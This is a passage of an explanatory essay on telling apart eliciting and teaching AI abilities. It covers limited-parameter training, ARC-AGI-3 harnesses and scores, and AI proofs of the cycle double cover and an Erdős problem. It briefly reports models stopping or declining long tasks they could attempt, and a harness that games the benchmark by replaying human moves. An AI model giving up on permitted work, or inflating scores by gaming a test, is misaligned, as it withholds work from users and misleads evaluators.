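One way to approach that problem is to limit how much training can add. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues allowed training to change only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and left all the others fixed. They measured how much of the improvement from full training this recovered:

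R = (score with k trained parameters − original score) / (score after full training − original score)

If full training raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, a limited version that reaches 50% has recovered half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These are tiny fractions of a model's billions of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 1,600 bits, the same as 200 characters of plain text. That seems too little to contain a whole skill, so most of what the models needed must already have been in the other parameters.

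Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a measure of how much a model learns from its training data. The model predicts each training answer before learning from it, and an answer to which it gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The measure is:

excess description length = (bits for all the answers, predicted one at a time during training) − (bits they would still cost under the final model)

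Suppose a model gives the first answer a probability of one in eight, learns from it, and then predicts all the others with certainty. The first answer takes 3 bits to encode and the rest take none. If the final model predicts every answer with certainty, the excess is 3 bits. A model that needed hundreds of examples to learn the same task would have a much larger excess, because each answer it couldn't yet predict would add more bits.

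*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real training. When training elicited an ability the model already had, a few bits in a single example could be enough to reach much of the model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Researchers can therefore use the amount of information to distinguish eliciting from teaching, at least when they can train the model and already know what good performance looks like.

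The result also depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse. If the 29 examples had contained everything a model needed, the smaller models should have benefited too. This suggests that the training elicited an ability the largest model already had, though that model may instead learn faster from the same examples.

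### What a count of bits leaves out

A small number of bits can still contain the decisive idea. "Put every block on the table, then build each stack from the bottom up" is a complete strategy for Blocksworld, and it takes about 70 characters, or fewer than 600 bits of plain text. The 100 parameters in Donoway's experiment could store more than that. The sentence works only for a solver that already has the concepts of block, table and stack and can plan the individual moves. Its shortness does show that the solver already had nearly everything else it needed, but the missing idea may have been the hardest part to find.

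The number of bits in a hint also doesn't measure the work needed to produce it. Telling a model whether a conjecture is true or false supplies at most 1 bit if both seemed equally likely, even if a mathematician spent ten years finding out. Similarly, an expert may need a career's experience to pick the right action from a list.

A person can also supply bits with a phrase that contains no information about the problem, by choosing when to use it. If a model gives the right answer one time in eight, a person who knows the answer and keeps writing "try again" until it appears has supplied 3 bits, as much as an expert who picks the right answer from a list of eight equally likely options. A count based only on the words of the prompt would miss these bits.

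### Changing one kind of help at a time

Running the same tasks with and without each part of the help shows more directly what that part contributed. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that write software for solving puzzles. The model wrote a heuristic, a short program that estimates how much work remains from any position. A separate planning program then searched for solutions, using these estimates to decide which positions to explore next.

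The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash three versions of the prompt: a basic one, one that added hints about the puzzle, and one that added a working heuristic for a different puzzle. With each version, Gemini wrote 20 heuristics for each of six kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld and a version of Tower of Hanoi.

| Prompt | Problems solved, out of 150 | Heuristics that crashed when run |
| --- | --- | --- |
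| Basic | 134 | 17.5% |
| With hints | 134 | 19.2% |
| With a working example | 134 | 7.5% |

Neither the hints nor the working example changed the number of problems solved. The hints made the search more efficient. With one common search method, the search using the best heuristic examined fewer positions on 77% of the problems that both versions solved, and two kinds of puzzle accounted for most of the reduction. The working example didn't make the search more efficient overall, but it more than halved the crashes because it showed Gemini how to connect its program to the planner.

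This is good evidence that Gemini didn't need the puzzle-specific hints to write a usable heuristic. But even the basic prompt gave it a lot of help. It included the full rules, a list of programming patterns to follow or avoid, and instructions to find the main bottleneck and combine several estimates of the remaining work. Meneguzzi and colleagues didn't remove any of this, so the test can't show whether Gemini would have used that approach without being told to.

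Taking the best of many heuristics for each problem also hides differences between the prompts, because a prompt that produces one good program in 20 gets the same credit as one that produces 20. The hints had a further advantage because they came from earlier work on the same puzzles. One hint includes the result that a single insight reduced the search on a particular Blocksworld problem from 2.37 million positions to 5,813, so that problem was no longer held out when the hint was tested on it.

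The measured effect of help can also depend on whether it is added to a basic prompt or removed from a full one. Suppose a model can solve a task with either a hint or an example but fails with neither. Adding either one to the basic prompt would turn failure into success, so each would seem essential, but removing either one from a prompt with both would change nothing, so each would seem useless. A complete test would therefore use four prompts: one with neither, one with both, and one with each alone. Meneguzzi and colleagues tested three of these and left out the prompt with both.

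### Counting hints and then testing transfer

Educational psychologists faced a similar problem with children. In the 1980s, Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed graduated prompting, in which a tester gives a child a problem, such as continuing a series of letters. If the child gets stuck, the tester offers a general hint, then increasingly specific ones that move toward a full explanation. The score is the number of hints the child needs before solving such problems alone.

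The tester then moves on to new problems and again counts the hints. Some of these problems use the same rules in different combinations, and others require a change to a rule. Campione and Brown found that children who needed fewer hints at first also tended to need fewer later, but the differences between children grew as the new problems became less like the original ones. The number of hints, especially on the new problems, helped predict how much a child would improve, beyond what an intelligence test or the child's unaided score could predict.

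A fixed order of hints would also make tests of language models easier to compare. An evaluator could start with a nudge, then point to the relevant part of the problem, name a method, and finally supply the whole procedure. But unlike a child, who remembers the lesson, a model usually keeps it only while the text remains in its prompt. The evaluator therefore has to choose whether to keep the hints in the prompt for the new problems, which tests whether the model can apply them more widely, or remove them, which tests whether it can solve those problems unaided.

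Two hints worth the same number of bits can give very different results on such a test. Anthropic's instruction to number each letter helps with any word, whereas the name of the faulty file in the Cybench task helps only with that task. An agent that needed the file name would probably need a new hint for the next system it tried to enter.

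## Support software written for the test: ARC-AGI-3

A well-designed harness, by contrast, can help an agent with many tasks. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that come without stated rules or goals. Some harnesses greatly raised models' scores on these games, and the foundation had to decide whether such scores measured the ability of the models or of the people who wrote the harnesses.

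In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic rules, and later levels combine them with new ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines a score that depends on how many actions the player takes:

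level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the model took to complete the level, and h is roughly the median number for people who completed it on their first attempt. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% for that level. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, a model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2) / 21, or 14%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on both levels, it scores less than 4%.

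The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

About ten members of the public tried each game, with the same short prompt as the models, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it. It describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

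### A harness written after seeing three games

Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses and showed them three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on all 25 public games, including the 22 the researchers hadn't seen. A team at Duke University wrote a harness that let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. The foundation gives scores for Opus 4.6 on two of the unseen games, BP35 and a variant of TR87.

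| Game | Opus 4.6, no added harness | Opus 4.6, Duke harness | People who finished the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% | 6 of 12 |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 of 14 |

The foundation concluded that the test's format didn't hold the models back, since Opus 4.6 could read the grid and reply correctly once it had the right support. It also concluded that harnesses built for the benchmark can't measure progress toward general intelligence, because their success on games their developers have seen doesn't carry over to games the developers haven't seen.

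The TR87 result is enough to support the conclusion about the format. The result also shows that Opus 4.6 must have worked out the game's rules itself, because the Duke team hadn't seen the game and so couldn't have put the solution into its harness. The foundation doesn't stress this point.

For the same reason, these two scores are poor evidence that harnesses don't transfer. By the foundation's account, TR87 and BP35 were both unfamiliar to the harness's developers, so the harness transferred to one new game and not to the other. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead describes TR87 as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, which would make the comparison a demonstration of overfitting.

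BP35 may simply be harder. Fewer people finished it, and it has remained difficult for models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on TR87 with the most capable harness but only 8.8% on BP35.

The average over many games would be better evidence than a pair of games. The Duke team's March 13 entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists a score of 50.2% on the public games for an agent that searches its game logs with code. If this was the harness that the foundation tested, then even perfect scores on the three known games would leave an average of about 43% on the other 22, which would be substantial transfer.

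### Overfitting to a game and overfitting to a kind of game

The foundation distinguishes two ways a high score can mislead. One is task-specific overfitting, which occurs when someone who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and then tests it on those games. In the extreme case, the harness contains the answers. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that replays people's moves and gets a perfect score on the public games.

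Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares an agent for games of this type in general, such as by training it on thousands of artificial lookalikes or writing a harness with advice like "try every key once and note what moves". Such advice would also help with unseen games, so a test on held-out games would detect task-specific overfitting, but detecting domain-specific overfitting requires a different kind of problem.

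The Duke team has run a limited test of that sort. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later harness that saves every board and action in a log, which the model can search with code. The team also tried it on NetHack, an old dungeon game in which a single run can take more than 10,000 actions. With the log, the agent scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same kind of coding agent without it. The log is therefore useful beyond ARC-AGI-3, though NetHack is still a turn-based game on a grid.

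The foundation kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the human intelligence used to prepare it for the test. It gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and created the community leaderboard for everything else. It also predicted that the best general ideas in harnesses would eventually become part of the models, as chains of thought had.

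### What the models were allowed to remember

Critics objected that this rule handicapped the models. *momom2's shortform* compared it to forbidding chains of thought on the foundation's first benchmark. People routinely use notes and tools to solve problems, so it seems odd to call a model unintelligent for failing without them.

The foundation has a good defense for testing models without tools, because the people it tested had no scratch pad or computer either. That defense doesn't cover memory, because a person playing the same game can remember a conclusion from five minutes ago without writing it down. Any software that feeds boards to a model needs a rule for how much of the past to include, so even the official test used a harness, which the foundation now calls the Standard harness. It kept the model's visible replies and discarded the private reasoning behind them. Once the history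 exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 boards of 4,096 cells each, it also dropped the oldest turns.

In a controlled experiment reported in *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) gave a small OpenAI model a fact early in a long series of steps and later asked it to choose the matching option from ten. With the full history, the model was right in all 200 trials. When the harness had dropped the fact and the model couldn't look it up again, it was right in 15, about what guessing would produce. When it could look the fact up, it did so and was right every time. A rule that a model works out for itself in a game may exist only in its reasoning. If the harness discards that reasoning, the model has to repeat its experiments, which uses up actions and lowers its score.

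Some failures come from a wrong theory of the game rather than from forgetting. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It built on that belief in the next level and never recovered. The models also often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout.

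OpenAI tested the memory explanation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced old turns with a summary when the history grew too long. The score rose to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. It estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

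OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just taken the record with 30.2%. That figure came from the semi-private games, so it can't be compared directly with Sol's 38.3%. But Sol's scores of 13.3% and 38.3% both came from one set of games, and Sol improved without being told how to play.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He said that differences between companies' settings could make comparisons unfair, but found this acceptable if the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

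### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness relied on the model to write down anything it would need later. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning and summarized long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons before each reply, four of which appear here.

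| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run (about $19,000 versus $26,000), presumably because Astra didn't have to work out each game again after every move. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

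Neither harness contained strategies for the games. The Provider Adapter gave Astra only what Astra had already written or seen, so a count of help in bits would come to zero for information about a game. The Duke harness, by contrast, was written by people for this benchmark after they had studied three of its games, and it gave the model a programming tool. Still, the two harnesses are more alike than the foundation's original description of a "handcrafted strategy" suggests, because the Duke harness also mainly gave the model access to its own history.

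The headline of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because the model produced the reasoning that the harness preserved. TNW makes a better point about a widely circulated comparison, which also appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol got that score with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. This is still a very large improvement, and memory can't account for it, since both models worked under the same restrictions. Preserving Sol's reasoning also didn't bring its score close to Astra's.

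OpenAI presented the result as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, declined to call Astra AGI. It accepted that Astra could learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people, as the benchmark required, but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The foundation now reports results from both harnesses.

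Lencevicius tested which part of the Provider Adapter mattered most by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The gap between the two harnesses was 63 percentage points. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed about 27 points of that gap, or about 54 when the prompt also contained the Standard harness's one-sentence invitation to "include any context you want to carry forward". Summarizing old turns and preserving the model's reasoning, without the invitation, closed the whole gap.

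These figures are rough because they come from a single run of each version on each game. If they are about right, this nudge added nearly 30 points to the score of a model that otherwise lost its earlier reasoning. The nudge worked by getting the model to save something it had already found out.

### Later models

By late November 2026, several models had reached nearly perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

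| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 2.82% |

The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its score for GPT-6 (99.95%) matches the result with preserved reasoning, and its score for GPT-5.6 (7.78%) matches the result with the Standard harness. Small differences between models in the list therefore mean little, and some large ones may be partly due to the harness.

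Because the semi-private games are secret, developers can't have built the games' solutions into a model or its harness. They could still have trained the model on similar games. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 once referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the right colors, although nobody had told it which number stood for which color.

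The secret games may also be easier than the foundation intended. Its paper describes them as significantly harder than the public games and different in kind, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize calls the public games the harder set and expects models to score higher on the semi-private ones. A near-perfect score shows that a model can learn new games of this type without instructions. It is weaker evidence of how the model would approach an unfamiliar problem that isn't a game.

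### Instructions for discovering the rules

Other developers wrote harnesses that supply a method for working out any game. *Schema* (2026) describes one of the most successful. The model has to write a program that predicts the next board after each possible action, test this program against every move it has made, and use it to search for a winning sequence of moves. On the public games, models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with this one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 25 games, compared with 14 and 15 when they had ordinary coding tools. *Schema* concludes that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

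In one test from the same work, the model's program correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves it was checked against on one level, so the model evidently understood the rules so far. It took 233 actions when it worked out its routes by hand and 65 when it used the harness's planning method. The score depends on the number of actions, so a model can lose most of the credit for a level whose rules it has discovered.

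People, however, supplied the excellent advice to write a program that predicts the board and test it against the record. Fox and colleagues compared two harnesses, which helps show how much such advice improves scores. Their own used a prompt of about 30 lines with no game strategies, while the other's prompt explained in about 600 lines how to build and update a simulator of the game. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the short prompt and 45.1% with the long one. Removing the log from the Duke team's harness lowered scores by 18 points on average across three models. Access to a complete record of the game seems to have mattered much more than instructions on how to analyze it.

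The harness with the long prompt also gave the model images and two helper agents, so we can't attribute the four points to the instructions alone. All these results come from the public games, which the harness developers could study.

### Harnesses written by models

The objection that the prompt's author may be the one solving the task is much weaker when the model writes the prompt, because finding what works is then part of the model's own work. Its instructions may still be useful only for the problem it wrote them for.

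Wang and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They let models revise their own harnesses using feedback from 45 programming and system administration tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on 34 held-out tasks. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, where the model could revise its harness for each game while playing it. Claude Opus 4.8 could save notes, write reusable instructions and build small tools, such as one that lists the differences between two boards. It averaged 77.5% on the public games, compared with 43.3% when it had a fixed harness and could only use earlier attempts to improve later ones. Both conditions had the same limit of 2,000 actions, so the gain didn't come just from having more tries. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, rose from 21.1% to 38.2% on average,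 and from 11.8% to 100% on the game TR87.

These results show that a model can do some of the work that harness authors had done for it. But each harness was fitted to the game on which it was scored, so the results don't show that lessons from one game help with another. Wang and colleagues also started from a harness that people had carefully designed, and counted each run's best score.

In October, Lehmann and Vahdati tested transfer between games in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). They gave each model a nearly empty project and told it to write a complete harness. The model then saw how its harness did on five public games and could revise it twice, with no advice from people. They used twenty other public games only for testing. They tried nine combinations of model and reasoning setting three times each, which produced 27 series of harnesses.

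| | Five games used for feedback | Twenty held-out games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of the first version | 26.1% | 24.5% |
| Change after two revisions | +8.4 points | +2.8 points |

The first versions did about equally well on both sets of games. A gap of 5.6 points opened only after the models began to learn from the feedback, as one would expect if they had partly fitted their software to the five games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped on average. Of the 27 final versions, 15 did better on held-out games than the original and 12 did worse. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the cost per game by more than three quarters and halved its score.

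The models could have kept an earlier version but never did. If Lehmann and Vahdati had always picked the version with the best score on the five feedback games, the gain on the held-out games would have been 4.5 points. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

Harnesses that people developed still scored higher with some of the same models. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40% on the held-out games with harnesses it had written and revised, while the same model scored 100% on every public game with Tycho, a harness that Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague had developed. But Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing its final design, so their distinction between feedback games and held-out games doesn't apply to that score.

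A good harness also couldn't make up for a weak model. A smaller model from Sol's family did no better with a harness that Sol had written. Sol itself scored near zero with harnesses that a Claude Sonnet model had written. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with harnesses it had written itself, so by the autumn of 2026 the best model hardly needed a person to write its support software for these games.

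Weaker models may fail to benefit even from good notes. *Continual-ARC* (2026) used puzzles from the foundation's first benchmark, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. With expert guidance, a GLM model solved 98% of a long series of these puzzles, saving programs and notes as it went. A Qwen model then received this material for 100 held-out puzzles built from the same basic operations, but the material made no measurable difference to its results.

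Before any training, Qwen solved 18 of the held-out puzzles with a harness and 31 with a simpler setup that stored nothing, so the harness itself was part of the problem. With expert guidance given to it directly, Qwen went from solving 13–26 puzzles to solving 22–33. After training on such guidance, it solved 47–52. Some of that gain came from learning to operate the harness, but the trained model also solved many more puzzles than untrained Qwen had without one, so it had learned something about the puzzles that it couldn't get from the notes.

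## Problems whose answer nobody knew: mathematics and physics

The ARC Prize Foundation knew the rules of all its games, so it could have put them in a prompt. Nobody knows the solution to an open problem in mathematics, so nobody can put it in a prompt or unknowingly lead the model to it, as Clever Hans's questioners led the horse to the right answers. But a person can still suggest an approach or tell the model to keep trying.

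### A warm-up for a black hole

A small hint can contain a lot of information, as an experiment with GPT-5 Pro shows. In Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the physicist Alex Lupsasca, of OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, describes asking the model for the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. These are continuous transformations that turn every solution of the equation into another solution. Lupsasca already knew the answer, because he had recently found three unexpected symmetries in work that he says the model had no access to.

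GPT-5 Pro reasoned for about 5 minutes and wrongly answered that the black-hole equation had no symmetries beyond trivial scalings. Lupsasca started a new conversation and first asked for the symmetries of the same equation in empty space. The model found those in about 10 minutes. He then repeated the original question, and after 18 minutes the model gave all three symmetries correctly.

He never told the model what any of the symmetries were. But the warm-up was closer to the real problem than it looks. The black-hole equation uses a distance r and the cosine x of an angle, while the warm-up used the distance ρ from an axis and the position z along it. If M is the black hole's mass and a measures its rotation, the link between them is:

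ρ = √((r² − 2Mr + a²)(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x

This substitution turns the black-hole equation into exactly the empty-space one, so a solver who has the empty-space symmetries needs only the right change of coordinates to get the black-hole ones. Lupsasca suggests this as one way the model may have found them.

Removing the black hole to make a warm-up problem is a natural first simplification, and a physicist who didn't know the answer might have tried it. But that physicist might also have believed the model's first reply, whereas Lupsasca knew it was wrong and so knew to try again. He also reports only one run of each version, so the first failure may have been due to chance. To measure what the warm-up contributed, he could have asked the original question many times without it, and many times after an unrelated warm-up.

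Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI helped GPT-5 Pro in a different way, by giving it an early version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function in small steps. The paper proved that the method has a desirable property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L limits how quickly the function's slope can change, and that the property can fail above 1.75/L. When asked to improve the result, the model proved the property up to 1.5/L. A later version of the paper, which Bubeck had but the model didn't, had already reached 1.75/L. Bubeck and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for hours, derived 1.75/L from the question alone, without the paper.

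### The cycle double cover prompt

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. The conjecture is that every graph has a collection of loops that together cover each edge exactly twice, unless the graph contains a bridge, an edge whose removal would cut one part off from another.

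Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* jokes that the model only had to be told not to give up. The full prompt, which OpenAI published as *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, contains more than that instruction.

| Part of the prompt | Information about the proof |
| --- | --- |
| Definitions and the exact conjecture | None beyond the question |
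| An instruction to assume that a proof exists | That the conjecture is true, which OpenAI could only guess |
| About ten kinds of approach, including "flow formulations" | Broad areas to search |
| Errors to look for, such as loops that use an edge twice | Ways in which a proof could fail |
| Up to 64 agents, most of them working independently at first | None |
| "Spend at least 8 hours on this" | None |

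The mention of flows is relevant because the proof starts from one. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* first reduces the problem to graphs with three edges at every point. It then uses an older theorem to get a flow, which here means a labeling of each edge with three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at every point cancel out.

The key step replaces each edge's label with a pair of labels. Around any point, each label must appear twice or not at all. The edges that share a label then form separate loops. Each edge has two labels, so the loops cover it exactly twice. The rest of the proof uses linear algebra to show that suitable pairs always exist.

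The prompt contains neither the older theorem nor the idea of using pairs. It listed flows, already a familiar tool in graph theory, among many other approaches without favoring any, so it gave only a weak hint. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort.

Much of the wording in the instructions would suit any conjecture. They forbid searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that OpenAI had used similar wording for other problems. The model also didn't follow all of the instructions literally. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* gives the running time as just under an hour, although 64 agents can do a lot of work in that time.

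### A single prompt from an amateur

Liam Price supplied even less. In April 2026, when he was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, he gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in the 1960s. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he didn't know the problem's history.

The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The prime numbers are one example. Each set A has a score:

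f(A) = sum of 1 / (a ln a) over all the numbers a in A

Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in a set are very large, its score can't be much more than 1. *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives the best earlier limit as about 1.399.

A commenter copied Price's prompt into *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion started by pr337h4m. Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of novel and creative proofs, and asked for a complete proof or disproof. After the problem, he added a reminder that the argument might need creative elements. He named the topic, which was obvious from the problem, but he didn't suggest a method or say whether the conjecture was true. The model reasoned for 80 minutes and produced a proof.

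The idea is to start with a large number and keep dividing it by randomly chosen factors. The chance of dividing n by a given power of a prime p is ln p / ln n, provided that power divides n. From 12, for example, the next number is 6 with probability 28%, 3 with probability 28%, and 4 with probability 44%. Each number in the chain divides the one before, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that the chain passes through each of the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the probability of passing through a member a is close to 1 / (a ln a), so the score can't be much more than 1 either.

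Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in neighboring areas. Jared Lichtman, who had set the earlier limit of 1.399, called the raw proof quite poor and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Experts then shortened and rewrote it. This help was substantial, but it came after the model had found the method, so it can't have been a hint.

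### What encouragement can do

Sean Goedecke had earlier argued that the models Apple tested declined to attempt long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (Goedecke, 2026), he extends the argument to research. He thinks models often stop because they underestimate what they can do, and that encouragement makes them try. He attributes the underestimate to their training text, which contains many statements that famous problems are unsolved and few examples of an AI solving one.

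Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a proof each time it seriously tries. It will almost certainly fail if it stops after one attempt, but it has about a 73% chance of finding the proof at least once in 64 independent attempts. A phrase with no mathematical content can therefore turn likely failure into likely success by making the model continue, as long as the chance per attempt is above zero.

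As an example of this limit, Goedecke reports that a small Qwen model, altered to remove its tendency to refuse, attempted Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and failed about halfway through.

The cycle double cover and Price's problem are evidence for elicitation because the pairs of labels and the random chains of divisors weren't in the prompts, and nobody who wrote the prompts knew them. The models must have found them by combining what they had learned in training with their own work on the problem. It's less clear whether they needed the encouragement. A single successful run can't show what would have happened without it, and Price's prompt did little more than ask for a proof.

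Encouragement during a run can carry more information. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes a message from Anthropic's work on cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that someone had seen the model's results and found them too easy. That person may not have known how to break the cipher, but was still judging which findings were worth pursuing.

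### Choosing problems and counting failures

Price often gave Erdős problems to models to see what they would produce. The successful conversation is public, but it doesn't show how many other problems he tried, or how often. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes its results from August 2026 as a selection, and it doesn't show how many other problems were tried either. Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of each success, less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. He also wanted to see the prompts.

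Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did report the failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini, all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its automatic checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
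| Answers that people found technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős had meant | 13 |
| Apparently new full or partial solutions | 4 |

Fifty technically correct answers relied on a flawed or misread version of the question. Nine of the 13 remaining problems already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched further. They judged that none of the final four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself. If they had announced only those four, readers couldn't have known whether Aletheia had tried four problems or 700.

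A valid proof of an open conjecture is still valid if it took a thousand attempts and the failures went unreported. The A::B test is different, because a mediocre prompt could have passed it by luck. Even with a valid proof, though, the failures change our estimate of how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

A person who picks the good attempt also contributes to the solution, supplying bits just as they would by choosing from a list of actions. With proofs, software can often do the picking instead. Lean, a language for writing mathematics, lets a computer accept or reject a finished proof, so the person who runs the check doesn't need to know how to solve the problem.

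Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) fixes both the problems and the number of attempts. Bloom chose 68 problems for their difficulty and interest, all of them open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and Lean checks the proofs. In the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. So AI could solve some of the problems, but one attempt on a fixed budget usually wasn't enough. The 3% is also too low an estimate for open problems in general, because Bloom deliberately chose hard ones.

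### First Proof

Letting mathematicians supply new problems also prevents people from selecting favorable ones. First Proof uses problems that researchers have solved but not published, so referees know the answers and models can't have learned them in training. In the first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that language models collectively solved at least six, but that in some cases it was hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the models.

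For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system had to use publicly available models and solve all ten problems within 24 hours, with no human input after the start. Two or three experts refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

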